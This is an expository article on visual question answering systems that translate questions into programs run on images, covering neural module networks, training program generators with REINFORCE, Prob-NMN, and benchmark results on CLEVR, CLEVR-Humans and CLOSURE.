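# Programs as Interpretable Latent Variables in Visual Question Answering

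## Answering a question about an image by running a program

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about a given image. For example, a system might receive a street photograph and the question "How many bikes are there?" and have to return a short answer. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, defined the free-form version of the task, in which people may ask whatever they like, and built a dataset of 204,721 photographs, with three questions for each photograph and ten people's answers to each question. An answer earns a third of a mark for each of the ten people who gave it word for word, up to a maximum of one mark.

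Many VQA systems are neural networks that map the image and the question directly to an answer. Others first turn the question into a program, a sequence or tree of named operations such as "find the cubes, keep the red ones, count them", and then run that program on the image. Researchers often call these systems interpretable because a person can read the program and inspect what each operation returned. Whether they are interpretable depends on how the term is defined and on how the system obtains its programs.

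### Right answers without looking

A network that goes straight from question to answer can score well while making little use of the image. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that in the original VQA dataset "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". For questions beginning "Do you see a", answering "yes" every time scores 87%, because people wrote their questions while looking at the picture and rarely asked about objects that weren't in it.

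Goyal and colleagues then had crowdworkers find, for each question, a second, similar image with a different answer, so that a guess from the question alone must get one of the two wrong. The winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, trained on the original data, scored 60.4% on the original questions and 54.2% on the balanced ones. A network that never received an image scored 48.2% on the original questions, most of the winner's score, and 41.4% on the balanced ones. The balancing was incomplete because workers had trouble with questions such as "What color is the banana?" and found no suitable second image for 22% of all questions.

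In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the banana example to illustrate the same failure in current vision-language models (language models that also take images as input), which may answer "yellow" for a banana that is visibly another colour. They scored each prediction by how strongly the question's words, compared with the image, pushed the model towards the answer it gives without an image. Pooled over nine models, accuracy was 96% for the lowest-scoring tenth of predictions and 15% for the highest-scoring tenth. Guessing from the question alone can also succeed on widely used benchmarks. According to *MMGist* (2026), models given only the question text reached 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge.

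Two further experiments also suggest that models sometimes answer without using the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), all eleven models were less accurate on questions whose writer had worked only from the image. The wording of these questions gave fewer clues to the answer, but they may simply be harder. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on a multiple-choice task about volume whose options kept a fixed layout. Scores on other tasks in the same test fell by up to 60 percentage points without images, so the models do use images some of the time, but nobody can tell when from the answer alone.

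Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016), in *CLEVR*, compared such systems to Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching him. Answer accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, cannot show whether a system is reasoning or reacting to cues, and a network without intermediate steps offers little else to examine. Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, concluded that complex questions might need a model with the reasoning built into its structure as an explicit program.

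### One program, step by step

Write *i* for the image, *x* for the question, *z* for the program and *a* for the answer. Vedantam, Desai and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Neural-symbolic Models for Interpretable Visual Question Answering*, use the question "Is there a cylinder left of a cube?" as their example. Its program, as a tree, looks like this:

```
exist
└── and
    ├── relate[left]
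    │   └── filter[cube]
    │       └── scene
    └── filter[cylinder]
        └── scene
```

The operations follow those of CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes, except that `relate[left]` is simplified to accept a set and return every object to the left of at least one member. CLEVR's version accepts a single object, so its programs first apply `unique`, which raises an error unless the set has exactly one member.

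An invented scene has a red cylinder, a green sphere, a blue cube and a grey cylinder in a row from left to right. Execution starts at the leaves of the tree and works up to the root.

| Step | What it should return | Output on this scene |
|---|---|---|
| `scene` | every object in the image | all four objects |
| `filter[cube]` | the cubes in its input | blue cube |
| `relate[left]` | objects left of something in its input | red cylinder, green sphere |
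| `filter[cylinder]` | the cylinders in its input | red cylinder, grey cylinder |
| `and` | objects present in both inputs | red cylinder |
| `exist` | "yes" if its input is not empty | yes |

A neural network that emits one symbol at a time has to output the tree as a sequence. The usual solution is prefix order, which puts each operation before its inputs: `exist`, `and`, `relate[left]`, `filter[cube]`, `scene`, `filter[cylinder]`, `scene`. Each operation takes a fixed number of inputs (two for `and`, none for `scene` and one for the others), so the sequence fits only one tree and needs no brackets.

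A system's program generator maps *x* to *z*, and its executor runs *z* on *i*. The executor can apply hand-written operations to a list of detected objects, as in the table, or it can consist of modules, which are small neural networks that each carry out one named operation. Modules usually pass each other graded values rather than a set, such as a heatmap over the image or a probability for each object.

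### Why the program is a latent variable

An ordinary VQA dataset supplies *i*, *x* and *a*. It does not supply *z*, although the model needs *z* to get from question to answer. Statisticians call such a quantity a latent variable: the model uses it, and the training data mostly do not show it. If the generator assigns probabilities to programs, the probability of an answer is a sum over all of them:

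p(a | i, x) = Σ_z p(z | x) p(a | z, i)

This sum has too many terms to compute one by one, except for simple questions. CLEVR's program vocabulary has 40 symbols and its longest programs are 25 symbols long, so there are about 10^40 possible sequences of that length, even if most of them are not valid programs.

The answer is also weak evidence about which program is right. If the tree above keeps its shape and only its words vary, with left or right for the relation and cube, sphere or cylinder in each filter, there are 18 possible programs. On the invented scene, 12 of them return "yes". One of these is the program above, and another ("Is there a cube right of a cylinder?") agrees with it on every possible scene. The other ten are spurious programs, which return the right answer without expressing the question. Removing the red cylinder gives a second scene, where the correct answer is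 "no". This rules out six of the spurious programs but leaves four.

A program annotation pairs a question *x* with its correct program *z*, so the program does not have to be inferred. Vedantam and colleagues therefore treat *z* as partly observed. They use a small teaching set of such pairs and a much larger set that contains only images, questions and answers.

### What annotations cost, and which datasets have them

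When a computer writes the questions, it can also supply their programs with no extra work. To make CLEVR, Johnson and colleagues sampled a random arrangement of three to ten simple objects, rendered it as an image, and kept the exact list of objects with their properties and positions. For each question, they filled in a program template, ran the program on that list to find the answer, and then put the program into English with a matching text template. They also rejected samples to even out the answers within each family of questions, which removed most but not all of the bias. On questions about existence, a network that was not shown the image still scored about 60%, where chance is 50%.

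*GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) applied a similar method to photographs, starting from existing descriptions of the objects in each photograph and the relations between them. For example, the question "What color is the apple on the white table?" comes with a program that selects the table, checks that it is white, moves to the apple on it and looks up the apple's colour. A network that was not shown the images answered 42.1% of GQA's questions correctly, compared with 89.3% for people.

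| Dataset | Images | Questions | Source of the wording | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPES | 15,616 grids of coloured shapes | 244 unique, all yes/no | synthetic | all |
| CLEVR (training part) | 70,000 rendered scenes | 699,989 | templates | all |
| CLEVR-Humans | CLEVR scenes | 17,817 training, 7,202 validation, 7,145 test | crowdworkers | none |
| GQA | 113,000 photographs | 22 million, or 1.7 million after balancing | templates | all |
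| NLVR2 | 127,502 photographs, in pairs | 107,292 examples from 29,680 sentences | crowdworkers | none |

The two datasets that people wrote in their own words don't include programs. For CLEVR-Humans, Johnson and colleagues (the 2017 team) asked crowdworkers to write questions about CLEVR scenes that a smart robot would find hard. *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs* (Suhr, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) presents NLVR2, which uses statements instead of questions. The task is to decide whether a statement is true of a pair of photographs. Each worker wrote a sentence that was true of two pairs and false of two others, so the same sentence appears with both labels and the label can't be predicted from the text alone.

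To annotate a question like these, someone has to translate it into the system's operations. The 2017 team call this expensive but give no figure. Suhr and colleagues paid an average of $0.65 for each unique sentence, which covered only the English. A program would presumably cost more, because the annotator must also know what every operation does. Some questions can't be translated at all. For example, CLEVR's operations cannot express "What color is the object with a unique shape?", because none of them picks out unique shapes.

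### The first neural module networks

In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) avoided the cost by deriving programs from the grammar of each question. They used an existing tool, the Stanford Parser, to mark the grammatical relations between words, and kept the relations close to the question word. "Is there a circle next to a square?" became `is(circle, next-to(square))`. Fixed rules then turned this form into a layout, which specifies the modules to use and how they connect. Words at the leaves became `attend` modules. Inner nodes became `re-attend` modules if they had one input and `combine` modules if they had two. The root became `measure` for a yes/no question and `classify` for any other.

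Under these rules, the cylinder question has the layout `measure[is](combine[and](attend[cylinder], re-attend[left](attend[cube])))`, which is the same tree as before with heatmaps in place of sets. `attend[cube]` scores every position in the image with a learned set of weights and returns a heatmap that should be bright over cubes. `re-attend[left]` receives only that heatmap and should shift the bright area to the left. `combine[and]` should keep the areas that are bright in both inputs, and `measure[is]` turns the result into "yes" or "no".

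Andreas and colleagues trained all the modules together, only to make the correct answer more probable. They stress that the module names are a notational convenience, and a module named for cats does not start out as a cat detector. They expected each module to learn the right behaviour because it has to work in many different layouts, and the heatmaps they present for SHAPES, the dataset they built for this purpose, match that expectation. The network answered 90.6% of SHAPES questions correctly, against 65.3% for a conventional network and 63.0% for always giving the more common answer. When trained without any of the longest questions, it still answered 89.7% of them correctly.

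The parser was a weak point. In a hand check of 50 parses, it handled 80 to 90% of questions about simple properties correctly but picked up irrelevant words in harder ones. For example, it parsed "Are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" as `be(people, likely)`. A follow-up, *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2016), uses the parser to propose several layouts and trains a network to choose among them from answers alone. It already writes *z* for the unobserved layout. When the CLEVR team tried that system, its parsing rules produced no layout for 28.9% of CLEVR questions, and the system fell back on a default. Later systems learn the program generator itself.

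For the photographs in the VQA dataset, Andreas and colleagues added an LSTM, a network that processes the question word by word, to the 2015 network and averaged its answer with that of the modules. They did this partly because the parser discards grammatical detail, so the modules treat "what is flying" and "what are flying" identically, although the answers should be "kite" and "kites". They also wanted the LSTM to supply sensible guesses, such as "brown" for the colour of a bear. The combination scored 54.8%. The modules alone scored 42.7%, less than the 48.8% of a separate LSTM that never saw an image. The layout gives no information about the added LSTM, which accounted for the gain over the modules alone.

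### Three questions inside "interpretable"

Vedantam and colleagues call a program legible if it expresses what the question asks, a term they took from research on robot motion. A program can give the correct answer without being legible. On the invented scene, a generator that swaps left for right produces a program that finds the grey cylinder and correctly returns "yes". A program that omits the cube and only checks for a cylinder also returns "yes". Johnson and colleagues found signs of such shortcuts in CLEVR by pruning each program to the smallest one that still gives the right answer on its image. For questions about an object's properties, the error rates of the systems they tested rose with the length of the pruned program and seemed unrelated to the length of the full one. On the invented scene, pruning leaves only `exist(scene)`, which checks whether the scene contains any object.

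Researchers usually measure legibility by program accuracy, the share of predicted programs that match the reference exactly. This is a little too strict. The program for "Is there a cube right of a cylinder?" counts as an error for the worked question, even though the two questions always have the same answer.

A legible program can still mislead if its steps don't do what they are named for. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin et al., 2020) introduced the term module-wise faithfulness for how closely each module's output matches what a reader would expect from its name. In the paper's example, the program checks the sentence "All the dogs are black" by comparing the number of dogs with the number of black dogs. The network correctly returned "False", but its `find[dogs]` module missed one of the dogs because it was already doing part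 of the filtering for black. Similarly, in the cylinder example, `relate[left]` could return only the red cylinder and leave out the green sphere. The later steps and the answer would be unchanged, but the fault would show when someone asked about a sphere left of a cube. To test for such faults systematically, Subramanian and colleagues needed people to mark the correct output of each step, which they obtained for 536 NLVR2 examples.

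Even with a legible program and faithful modules, the answer may not depend on the program alone. Add a question-only LSTM, like the one of 2015, to a system that runs every step of the worked program correctly. The steps lead to "yes", and the LSTM, having learned that "Is there a" usually goes with "yes", agrees. Take away the red cylinder, and the steps lead to an empty set while the system may go on answering "yes", if the LSTM carries enough weight. Information has bypassed the program. Vedantam and colleagues rule this out by assumption. In their model, once the image and the program are fixed, the question makes no further difference to the answer:

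p(a | i, x, z) = p(a | i, z)

One can test a system for this by holding *i* and *z* fixed, changing the question, and checking whether the answer probabilities move.

A bypass can be much harder to notice than a second network. In 2017 Hu and colleagues built a module network in which many modules also received a weighted mixture of the question's words. It reached 96.19% answer accuracy on SHAPES without any program annotations, but Vedantam and colleagues argue that its programs no longer had to explain the answers, because information from the question leaked through those mixtures. Berlot-Attwell (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic VQA*, describes how such a leak can also distort what the modules learn. For "red objects left of the cube", a `relate[left]` module with access to the word "red" may learn to return things that are both red and to the left, in which case its name no longer describes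 what it does.

Closing the bypass also does not guarantee that people can understand the program. A generator trained only on answers could use the operations as an arbitrary code for the question, which the modules then learn to decode. The equation would still hold, but a person would learn nothing from reading the program.

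## Predicting the program from the question

The module networks of 2015 took each layout from a parser and a set of fixed rules, so training could not correct a badly chosen layout. In their 2016 follow-up, Andreas and colleagues also trained the system to choose the layout, using only images, questions and answers.

### Choosing among a few layouts

The 2016 system still begins with a grammatical parse. It collects the nouns, verbs and prepositional phrases attached to the question word or to a form of "be", and turns each into a fragment of a layout. An ordinary noun or verb becomes a `find` module, and a prepositional phrase becomes a `relate` module on top of a `find`. The system then forms subsets of these fragments, joins the members of each subset with `and`, and adds either a module that checks whether anything is there or one that describes it. If the parse is correct, "Is there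 a cylinder left of a cube?" gives two fragments, `find[cylinder]` and `relate[left](find[cube])`. These form three non-empty subsets, each of which can take either top module, so there are six candidate layouts.

A small network scores the candidate layouts using an LSTM's summary of the question and features of each layout, such as how many modules of each type it contains. A softmax converts the scores into probabilities, p(z | x). Scoring six layouts takes little computation, but running each of them on an image takes a lot, so during training the system samples one layout and runs only that one. The modules in it learn by ordinary backpropagation, while the scorer learns by REINFORCE (explained below), with the log-probability of the correct answer as its reward.

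Learning from answers alone is feasible here because the parser leaves the scorer only a handful of layouts to choose from, whereas a system that wrote CLEVR programs from scratch would face about 10^40 possible sequences. For the photographs of the VQA dataset, Andreas and colleagues narrowed the choice further, to layouts with at most two `find` modules and no `relate`. Accuracy was 59.4%, against 58.7% for the latest version of their network with fixed layouts. The gain was larger on a small set of geography questions that they had modified to need more varied layouts (42.9% against 35.7%). The version for photographs also used the summary of the question directly to predict the answer, so information could still bypass the layout.

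A scorer can't choose a layout that the parser never proposed. When Johnson and colleagues ran the parsing code on CLEVR's "What material is the big purple cylinder?", it produced fragments for "big" and "purple" but none for "cylinder".

### Writing the program one symbol at a time

In 2017 Johnson and colleagues dropped the parser and trained a program generator that can write any sequence of operations. It consists of two LSTMs. The encoder reads the question word by word and summarises it as a list of 256 numbers. The decoder receives this summary, together with the symbol it produced last, and returns a probability for every symbol that could come next. The probability of a whole program is the product over its symbols:

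p(z | x) = p(z₁ | x) · p(z₂ | z₁, x) · p(z₃ | z₁, z₂, x) · …

After training, the generator takes the most probable symbol at each step, producing a program in prefix order that converts back into a tree.

The decoder can produce a sequence that doesn't fit a tree, so Johnson and colleagues repair such sequences. They fill missing inputs with `scene` and discard any symbols left over once the tree is complete. Suppose the decoder stops early on the cylinder question, after `exist`, `and`, `relate[left]`, `filter[cube]`, `scene`. The `and` has only one input, so the repair adds a `scene` as the other. The program now runs, but it checks whether anything is to the left of a cube. On the invented scene from the previous section, it correctly returns "yes". If we remove the red cylinder, the correct answer becomes "no", but the program still returns "yes" because the green sphere is left of the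 cube.

### One design for every module

In the 2015 network, each type of module had its own hand-designed form, and most output a heatmap. Johnson and colleagues use one generic module design. A standard image-recognition network, ResNet-101, first converts the image into a 14 × 14 grid with 1,024 numbers at each position. The `scene` module reduces these to 128 per position. Every other module takes grids of this smaller size and returns one of the same size.

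A module with one input, such as `filter[cube]`, is a residual block. It applies two layers of learned 3 × 3 filters to its input *h* and adds the result back to *h*:

output = ReLU(h + W₂ ∗ ReLU(W₁ ∗ h))

Here ∗ is convolution, W₁ and W₂ are the module's own weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A module with two inputs, such as `and`, stacks them into a grid with 256 numbers per position, compresses this to 128 per position and passes the result through a similar block. At the root of the tree, a classifier shrinks the last grid and sends it through two ordinary network layers to get a probability for each possible answer.

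Because all the grids have the same size, any valid program can be assembled into a working network. But nothing in the design makes `filter[cube]` a filter or `and` an intersection, so each module has to learn its role in training. Johnson and colleagues offer images as evidence that this happens, and these need a closer look later. An advantage over the 2016 system is that the executor receives the image and the program but not the question, so the condition p(a | i, x, z) = p(a | i, z) holds by construction.

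### Why the gradient stops at the program

Backpropagation computes how much the error would change if each weight changed very slightly. It can do this through the modules but not through the choice of program. If the decoder gives `left` a probability of 0.2 and `right` 0.8, a very slight change in its weights still leaves `right` more probable. The program, the answer and the error stay the same, so the gradient is zero. At the point where `left` becomes more probable than `right`, the program changes abruptly and the gradient doesn't exist.

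REINFORCE avoids the problem by sampling programs instead of always taking the most probable one. Let R(z) be the reward for running program *z* and θ the generator's weights. The average reward is

J(θ) = Σ_z p_θ(z | x) R(z)

This does change smoothly with θ, because the probabilities do. Since ∇p = p ∇log p, its gradient is

∇J = Σ_z p_θ(z | x) R(z) ∇log p_θ(z | x)

which is an average over programs drawn from the generator. One sampled program therefore gives an unbiased, if noisy, estimate. To reduce the noise, one can subtract a baseline *b* that does not depend on the sampled program:

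∇J ≈ (R(z) − b) ∇log p_θ(z | x)

Subtracting *b* doesn't change the average, because the probabilities sum to one and ∇log p therefore averages to zero. In Johnson and colleagues' system, the reward is 0 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The baseline is a moving average of past rewards, and each update sets it to 99% of its old value plus 1% of the new reward.

One example is the cylinder question on the scene without the red cylinder, where the correct answer is "no". We assume that the modules already work and that the generator is certain of everything except the relation, which has the probabilities above. If the generator has recently been right 60% of the time, *b* is −0.4. A softmax converts two scores into the two probabilities, so the derivative of log p(left) is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 with respect to the score of `left` and −0.8 with respect to the score of `right`.

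Suppose the generator samples `left`. The answer, "no", is correct, so the reward is 0 and R − b is 0.4. With a step size of 0.5 (far larger than a real one, to make the change visible), the score of `left` rises by 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16 and the score of `right` falls by 0.16. The probability of `left` rises from 0.20 to 0.256, and the baseline moves to −0.396. Without a baseline, the scores would not have changed, because the reward is 0. If the generator samples `right` instead, the answer is wrong, R − b is −0.6, and the probability of `left` rises to 0.220.

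If the red cylinder is put back, both relations lead to the correct answer, "yes". The spurious program then earns the same reward as the correct one, so the update favours whichever relation the generator sampled. Sampling `left` raises its probability to 0.256 as before, and sampling `right` lowers the probability of `left` to 0.188. Sampling `left` changes the scores four times as much but happens a quarter as often, so the changes cancel on average.

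### Three steps instead of one

In principle, one could start the generator and the modules from random weights and train both on answers alone, but Johnson and colleagues found this difficult in practice. Unlike in the example above, the modules don't work at first, so the right program is no more likely than a wrong one to produce the right answer, and the reward contains almost no information about the program. The modules also need a trained generator. `relate[left]` can only learn to find things on the left if it appears in programs for questions about things on the left, and a random generator puts it anywhere. The reward is also a single number for the whole program, so a wrong answer lowers the probability of all its symbols, including the correct ones.

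Vani, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) describe the same circular dependence in *Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA* and add that joint training alone does not produce programs with a sensible, reusable structure.

Johnson and colleagues break the circle with a small number of program annotations:

1. They train the generator on annotated pairs of *x* and *z* to make each correct symbol probable given the ones before it. This is ordinary supervised learning and involves no images.
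2. They freeze the generator, let it predict a program for every question in the training set, and train the modules by backpropagation to produce the right answers with those programs.
3. They train both parts together on images, questions and answers, with REINFORCE for the generator and backpropagation for the modules.

By the second step most programs are roughly right, so each module mostly appears where it should. Training the modules on predicted instead of true programs lowers answer accuracy by about three percentage points, and the third step recovers some of that loss. Only the first step uses annotations. In the third, only the answers keep the generator close to the programs it learned from. The probabilistic objective of Vedantam and colleagues addresses this weakness.

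### Accuracy on CLEVR

Johnson and colleagues trained the two parts separately on the true programs when they used all 700,000 annotations, and followed the three steps when they used fewer. Their results, given as the percentage of questions answered correctly, include two question types that show where the annotations matter most.

| System | All questions | Counting | "Are there fewer … than …?" |
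|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for each question type | 42.1 | 34.6 | 51.6 |
| LSTM without the image | 47.0 | 42.5 | 73.2 |
| Best network without programs | 73.2 | 59.7 | 83.7 |
| People | 92.6 | 86.7 | 87.0 |
| Programs, 9,000 annotations | 88.6 | 79.7 | 76.1 |
| Programs, 18,000 annotations | 95.4 | 90.1 | 97.1 |
| Programs, 700,000 annotations | 96.9 | 92.7 | 99.0 |

The model with 18,000 annotations comes within 1.5 points of the one with 700,000. Halving the annotations to 9,000 lowers accuracy by another 6.8 points. The losses are largest, at about 20 points, on questions about whether one number is smaller or larger than another, and on the "fewer" questions the model falls below the best network without programs. Programs for these questions must find and count two sets of objects, which gives more chances for a wrong symbol. That can't be the whole explanation, because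 questions about whether two numbers are equal also require two counts, and accuracy on those drops by only 8.7 points.

A preprint of the paper gives 9,000 as 2% of the available programs, and the published version gives it as 1%. The percentage depends on whether repeated programs are counted. Nine thousand is 1.3% of the 700,000 annotations, which include many repeats, and 2% of the approximately 450,000 different programs.

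The generator has not memorised the programs, but it was probably trained on all their structures, a possibility that Johnson and colleagues raise themselves. CLEVR's questions come from fewer than a hundred templates, and questions from the same template have programs of the same shape, so 18,000 randomly chosen annotations would include about 200 from each template.

Vani and colleagues later reached a similar accuracy with only 100 annotated programs. They repeatedly replace the generator and the modules with new ones, and train each new generator briefly on its predecessor's programs. Regular patterns, such as always using the same symbol for the same operation, are quicker to learn than arbitrary ones, so the new generator is more likely to learn them in that short time. The 100 annotated programs stay in the training data throughout.

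### Longer questions and new colours

To test the generator on structures without annotations, Johnson and colleagues divided CLEVR's question templates into short ones, whose programs average fewer than 16 symbols, and long ones. They trained a model on short questions only, with annotations for some of them (18,000 in the paper's text, 25,000 in its table). It answered 95.9% of short questions correctly but only 55.3% of long ones. The best network without programs, trained on the same short questions, scored 64.3% on the long ones, and an LSTM given only the question scored 48.6%.

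The predicted programs mentioned the right objects but were too short. For example, one question compares the number of matte blocks in a certain place with the number of red rubber spheres to the left of a large red cylinder. The correct program has 20 symbols, but the generator produced a 15-symbol program that leaves out the spheres and compares the blocks with the large red cylinders.

Johnson and colleagues then fine-tuned the generator on short and long questions together, with REINFORCE and no further annotations. Accuracy on long questions rose to 77.8%, compared with 67.8% for the network without programs after training on the same questions. They kept the modules frozen, so the whole gain came from better programs. The modules must therefore already have been able to run many programs longer than any in their training. This shows that the generator can learn new structures from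 answers alone when the modules already work. But accuracy on long questions is still far below the 95.6% on short questions, and answer accuracy doesn't measure how many of the new programs are spurious.

A second test changes the images but not the programs. In CLEVR-CoGenT, a variant of CLEVR, the training images contain cubes in four colours and cylinders in four others, and the test images swap the two sets. The model's accuracy fell from 96.6% to 73.7%. The modules are the likely cause here, because if every red object in training is a cylinder or a sphere, `filter[red]` can partly rely on shape. Fine-tuning on 30,000 questions about the swapped colours raised accuracy on them to 92.7%, but accuracy on the original colours dropped to 76.1%.

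### Questions that people wrote

CLEVR-Humans has no program annotations, so the generator must adapt from answers alone. Before adaptation, the model trained with 18,000 CLEVR program annotations answered 54.0% of CLEVR-Humans questions correctly. Johnson and colleagues then fine-tuned the generator on the human training questions, again with the modules frozen, and accuracy rose to 66.6%. The best network without programs improved from 50.4% to 57.6%.

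Some of the new programs are exactly right. CLEVR's questions never use the word "box", but for "Is there a blue box in the items?" the generator learned to write a program that looks for a blue cube. Other programs reach the right answer through the wrong steps. For "What shape object is farthest right?", the program finds a blue cylinder, moves to an object on its right and returns that object's shape. The answer, "cylinder", is correct, but the generator had no basis for choosing a blue cylinder, because the question doesn't mention one and the generator never receives the image. CLEVR's operations cannot select the rightmost object.

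Program-based models lost their lead on these questions. *Latent Compositional Representations Improve Systematic Generalization in Grounded Question Answering* (Bogin, Subramanian and colleagues, 2020) lists later results on the same test set of 81.5% for MAC and 75.9% for FiLM, two networks that answer without generating a program.

### New combinations of familiar phrases

People's questions mix new words with new kinds of reasoning, so a failure can have many causes. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) is a cleaner test in which every word and operation is familiar from CLEVR and only the combination is new. CLEVR refers to objects by their position ("left of the cube") and by matching them to another object ("the same size as the cube"), but it uses matching in fewer contexts. CLOSURE puts matching phrases where CLEVR only allows positional ones. For instance, CLEVR can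 ask about a thing that is left of one object and in front of another, and CLOSURE changes the second condition to "the same size as another".

Each of the seven tests has 3,600 questions. Bahdanau and colleagues retrained the model of Johnson and colleagues on CLEVR, giving its generator all 700,000 annotations, and ran it with both the programs it predicted and the true ones. Comparing the two separates the generator's errors from the modules'. They did the same with a new kind of module that passes on a vector, a single list of numbers, instead of a grid. The table gives answer accuracy in per cent, and its second column shows the original model's accuracy on the most similar CLEVR questions.

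| New combination | Similar CLEVR questions | Grid modules, predicted programs | Grid modules, true programs | Vector modules, predicted programs | Vector modules, true programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| position inside a match | 98.3 | 95.6 | 98.1 | 97.2 | 98.5 |
| match inside a position | 98.3 | 79.8 | 79.3 | 97.3 | 98.7 |
| match in a comparison | 99.2 | 89.2 | 90.7 | 95.3 | 98.5 |
| match and position in a comparison | 98.9 | 89.8 | 91.2 | 94.4 | 98.4 |
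| position "and" match | 99.0 | 37.6 | 64.9 | 32.5 | 86.3 |
| plain description "or" match | 94.4 | 34.1 | 44.8 | 64.9 | 91.5 |
| position "or" match | 93.1 | 25.5 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 88.6 |

The original grid modules fail on several tests even when they run the true program. Modules are supposed to be freely recombinable, but these had learned to work only in the arrangements they were trained in. The vector modules come close to their CLEVR accuracy on every test except "and". Bahdanau and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the narrower channel between modules, because two variants that kept the grids did worse.

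Better modules don't help if the program is wrong. On the three tests with "and" or "or", the vector modules scored 27 to 54 points lower with predicted programs than with correct ones. The results also varied widely between training runs, although every run had the same 700,000 annotations. On the first "or" test the standard deviation was 25 points, so whether a generator handled the new combination correctly depended heavily on chance. A system with hand-written operations, which has no modules that could be badly trained, did no better on these tests, scoring 33% to 70%. MAC, the network without programs, scored higher than that system on all three (64% to 75%) but only about 65% on the two comparison tests, where the program-based systems did well.

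Other experiments also find both kinds of error. *Grammar-Based Grounded Lexicon Learning* (2022) reports that an existing system's question parser sometimes produced a program with the right shape but a wrong symbol, such as one that counted cubes when the question asked for the number of spheres to the right of the cube. In *Transformer Module Networks for Systematic Generalization in Visual Question Answering* (2022), Yamada, D'Amario and colleagues built the modules from Transformer layers, the standard component of language models, and improved on an ordinary Transformer's 57.4% on CLOSURE by more than 30%. They supplied the true programs, however, so the result doesn't show how well the programs can be predicted. Dividing a network into more modules can also lower accuracy. In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021), giving groups of operations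 their own image-processing layers lowered the vector modules' accuracy on the "and" test from 86.3% to 65.8%, even with true programs.

Bahdanau and colleagues also measured how quickly the systems recover when they get 36 training questions from each test. With true programs for these questions, the system with hand-written operations reached 100% on all seven tests. When trained with REINFORCE on answers only, it did almost as well on six tests but reached just 51.2% on "and". The right programs for that test had such a low probability that the generator never sampled them, so REINFORCE couldn't reward them. MAC, which backpropagation can adjust regardless of its current answers, reached 93.0% on the same test.

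Bogin and colleagues avoid sampling by computing a weighted mixture of all the ways to split a phrase in two, so the gradient can pass through. For every phrase in the question, their model estimates which objects the phrase refers to by combining the estimates for its two parts. Trained on CLEVR answers without program annotations, it scored 96.1% on CLOSURE, compared with 77.2% for the system with hand-written operations and 94.4% for the vector modules with true programs. (One of the seven tests contained ambiguous questions, and Bogin and colleagues accepted either reading if the model used it consistently.) The most heavily weighted splits form a tree that a person can inspect, with a set of objects at each phrase. A single general-purpose module does most of the visual work, though, so the tree is less specific than a program. The final classifier also receives a summary of the whole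 question along with the selected objects, so information can again bypass the tree.

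## Treating the program as a random variable

When Johnson and colleagues fine-tuned their program generator without annotations, the answer was the only evidence of whether a program was correct, and many wrong programs produce the right answer. The wording of the question is much better evidence. A program containing `relate[right]` may return a correct "yes", but it is unlikely to have generated a question containing "left of". Vedantam and colleagues' probabilistic neural module network, Prob-NMN, uses this evidence.

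### From program to question and answer

Prob-NMN describes how questions and answers about an image *i* could arise. Chance picks a program *z*, the program gives rise to a question *x*, and running the program on the image gives an answer *a*:

p(x, z, a | i) = p(z) p(x | z) p(a | z, i)

CLEVR's template questions arise roughly this way. A system that answers questions must instead infer the program *z* from the question *x*. It needs the posterior, which Bayes' rule gives as p(z | x) = p(z) p(x | z) / p(x). But p(x) is a sum over all possible programs, and there are far too many to go through, so Prob-NMN also trains an inference network, q(z | x), to approximate the posterior.

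| Part | What it gives | Network | In earlier module networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(z), the program prior | how probable a program is before any question | an LSTM that predicts each symbol from the ones before it | no |
| p(x \| z), question reconstruction | how probable the question's wording is, given the program | a pair of LSTMs that read a program and write a question | no |
| p(a \| z, i), the executor | how probable an answer is when the program runs on the image | one small network (module) per program symbol | yes |
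| q(z \| x), the inference network | a guess at the program, given the question | a pair of LSTMs that read a question and write a program | yes |

The inference network does the same job as Johnson and colleagues' program generator. The two systems differ mainly in what they use to train this component.

Vedantam and colleagues train the program prior first, on programs without questions, and then keep it fixed. For SHAPES they simulated 1,848 different programs by repeatedly picking a random permitted next symbol and discarding sequences that broke further rules. For CLEVR they used every program in the training set. A CLEVR model with 1,000 annotated questions has therefore also learned from about 700,000 programs whose questions it was not shown. Someone starting on a new kind of question would have no such collection. They could simulate programs from the syntax, as with SHAPES, but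 these may not have the same frequencies as the programs behind real questions.

### What the model assumes to be independent

Without any assumptions, the joint probability would be p(z | i) p(x | z, i) p(a | x, z, i). Prob-NMN drops the image from the first two factors and the question from the last.

Dropping the question from the last factor means the answer depends on the question only through the program, which is the condition from the first section. This condition holds because, as in Johnson and colleagues' system, the modules never receive the question.

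Dropping the image means that each program is as likely to come up for one image as for any other. This is false for questions that people write, since they mostly ask about things they can see. It is also false for CLEVR, where a program with a `unique` step needs an image with exactly one matching object. Vedantam and colleagues compare their assumption to "weak sampling" in research on concept learning, where examples are chosen without regard to the concept and labelled afterwards. They suggest that the answer variable could also include a label for whether the question is relevant to the image.

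The false assumption probably does little harm when the system answers a question, because the question already contains most of the evidence about its program. It matters more when the model runs in reverse. Given an image and an answer, one can ask which programs might have led from one to the other:

p(z | a, i) ∝ p(z) p(a | z, i)

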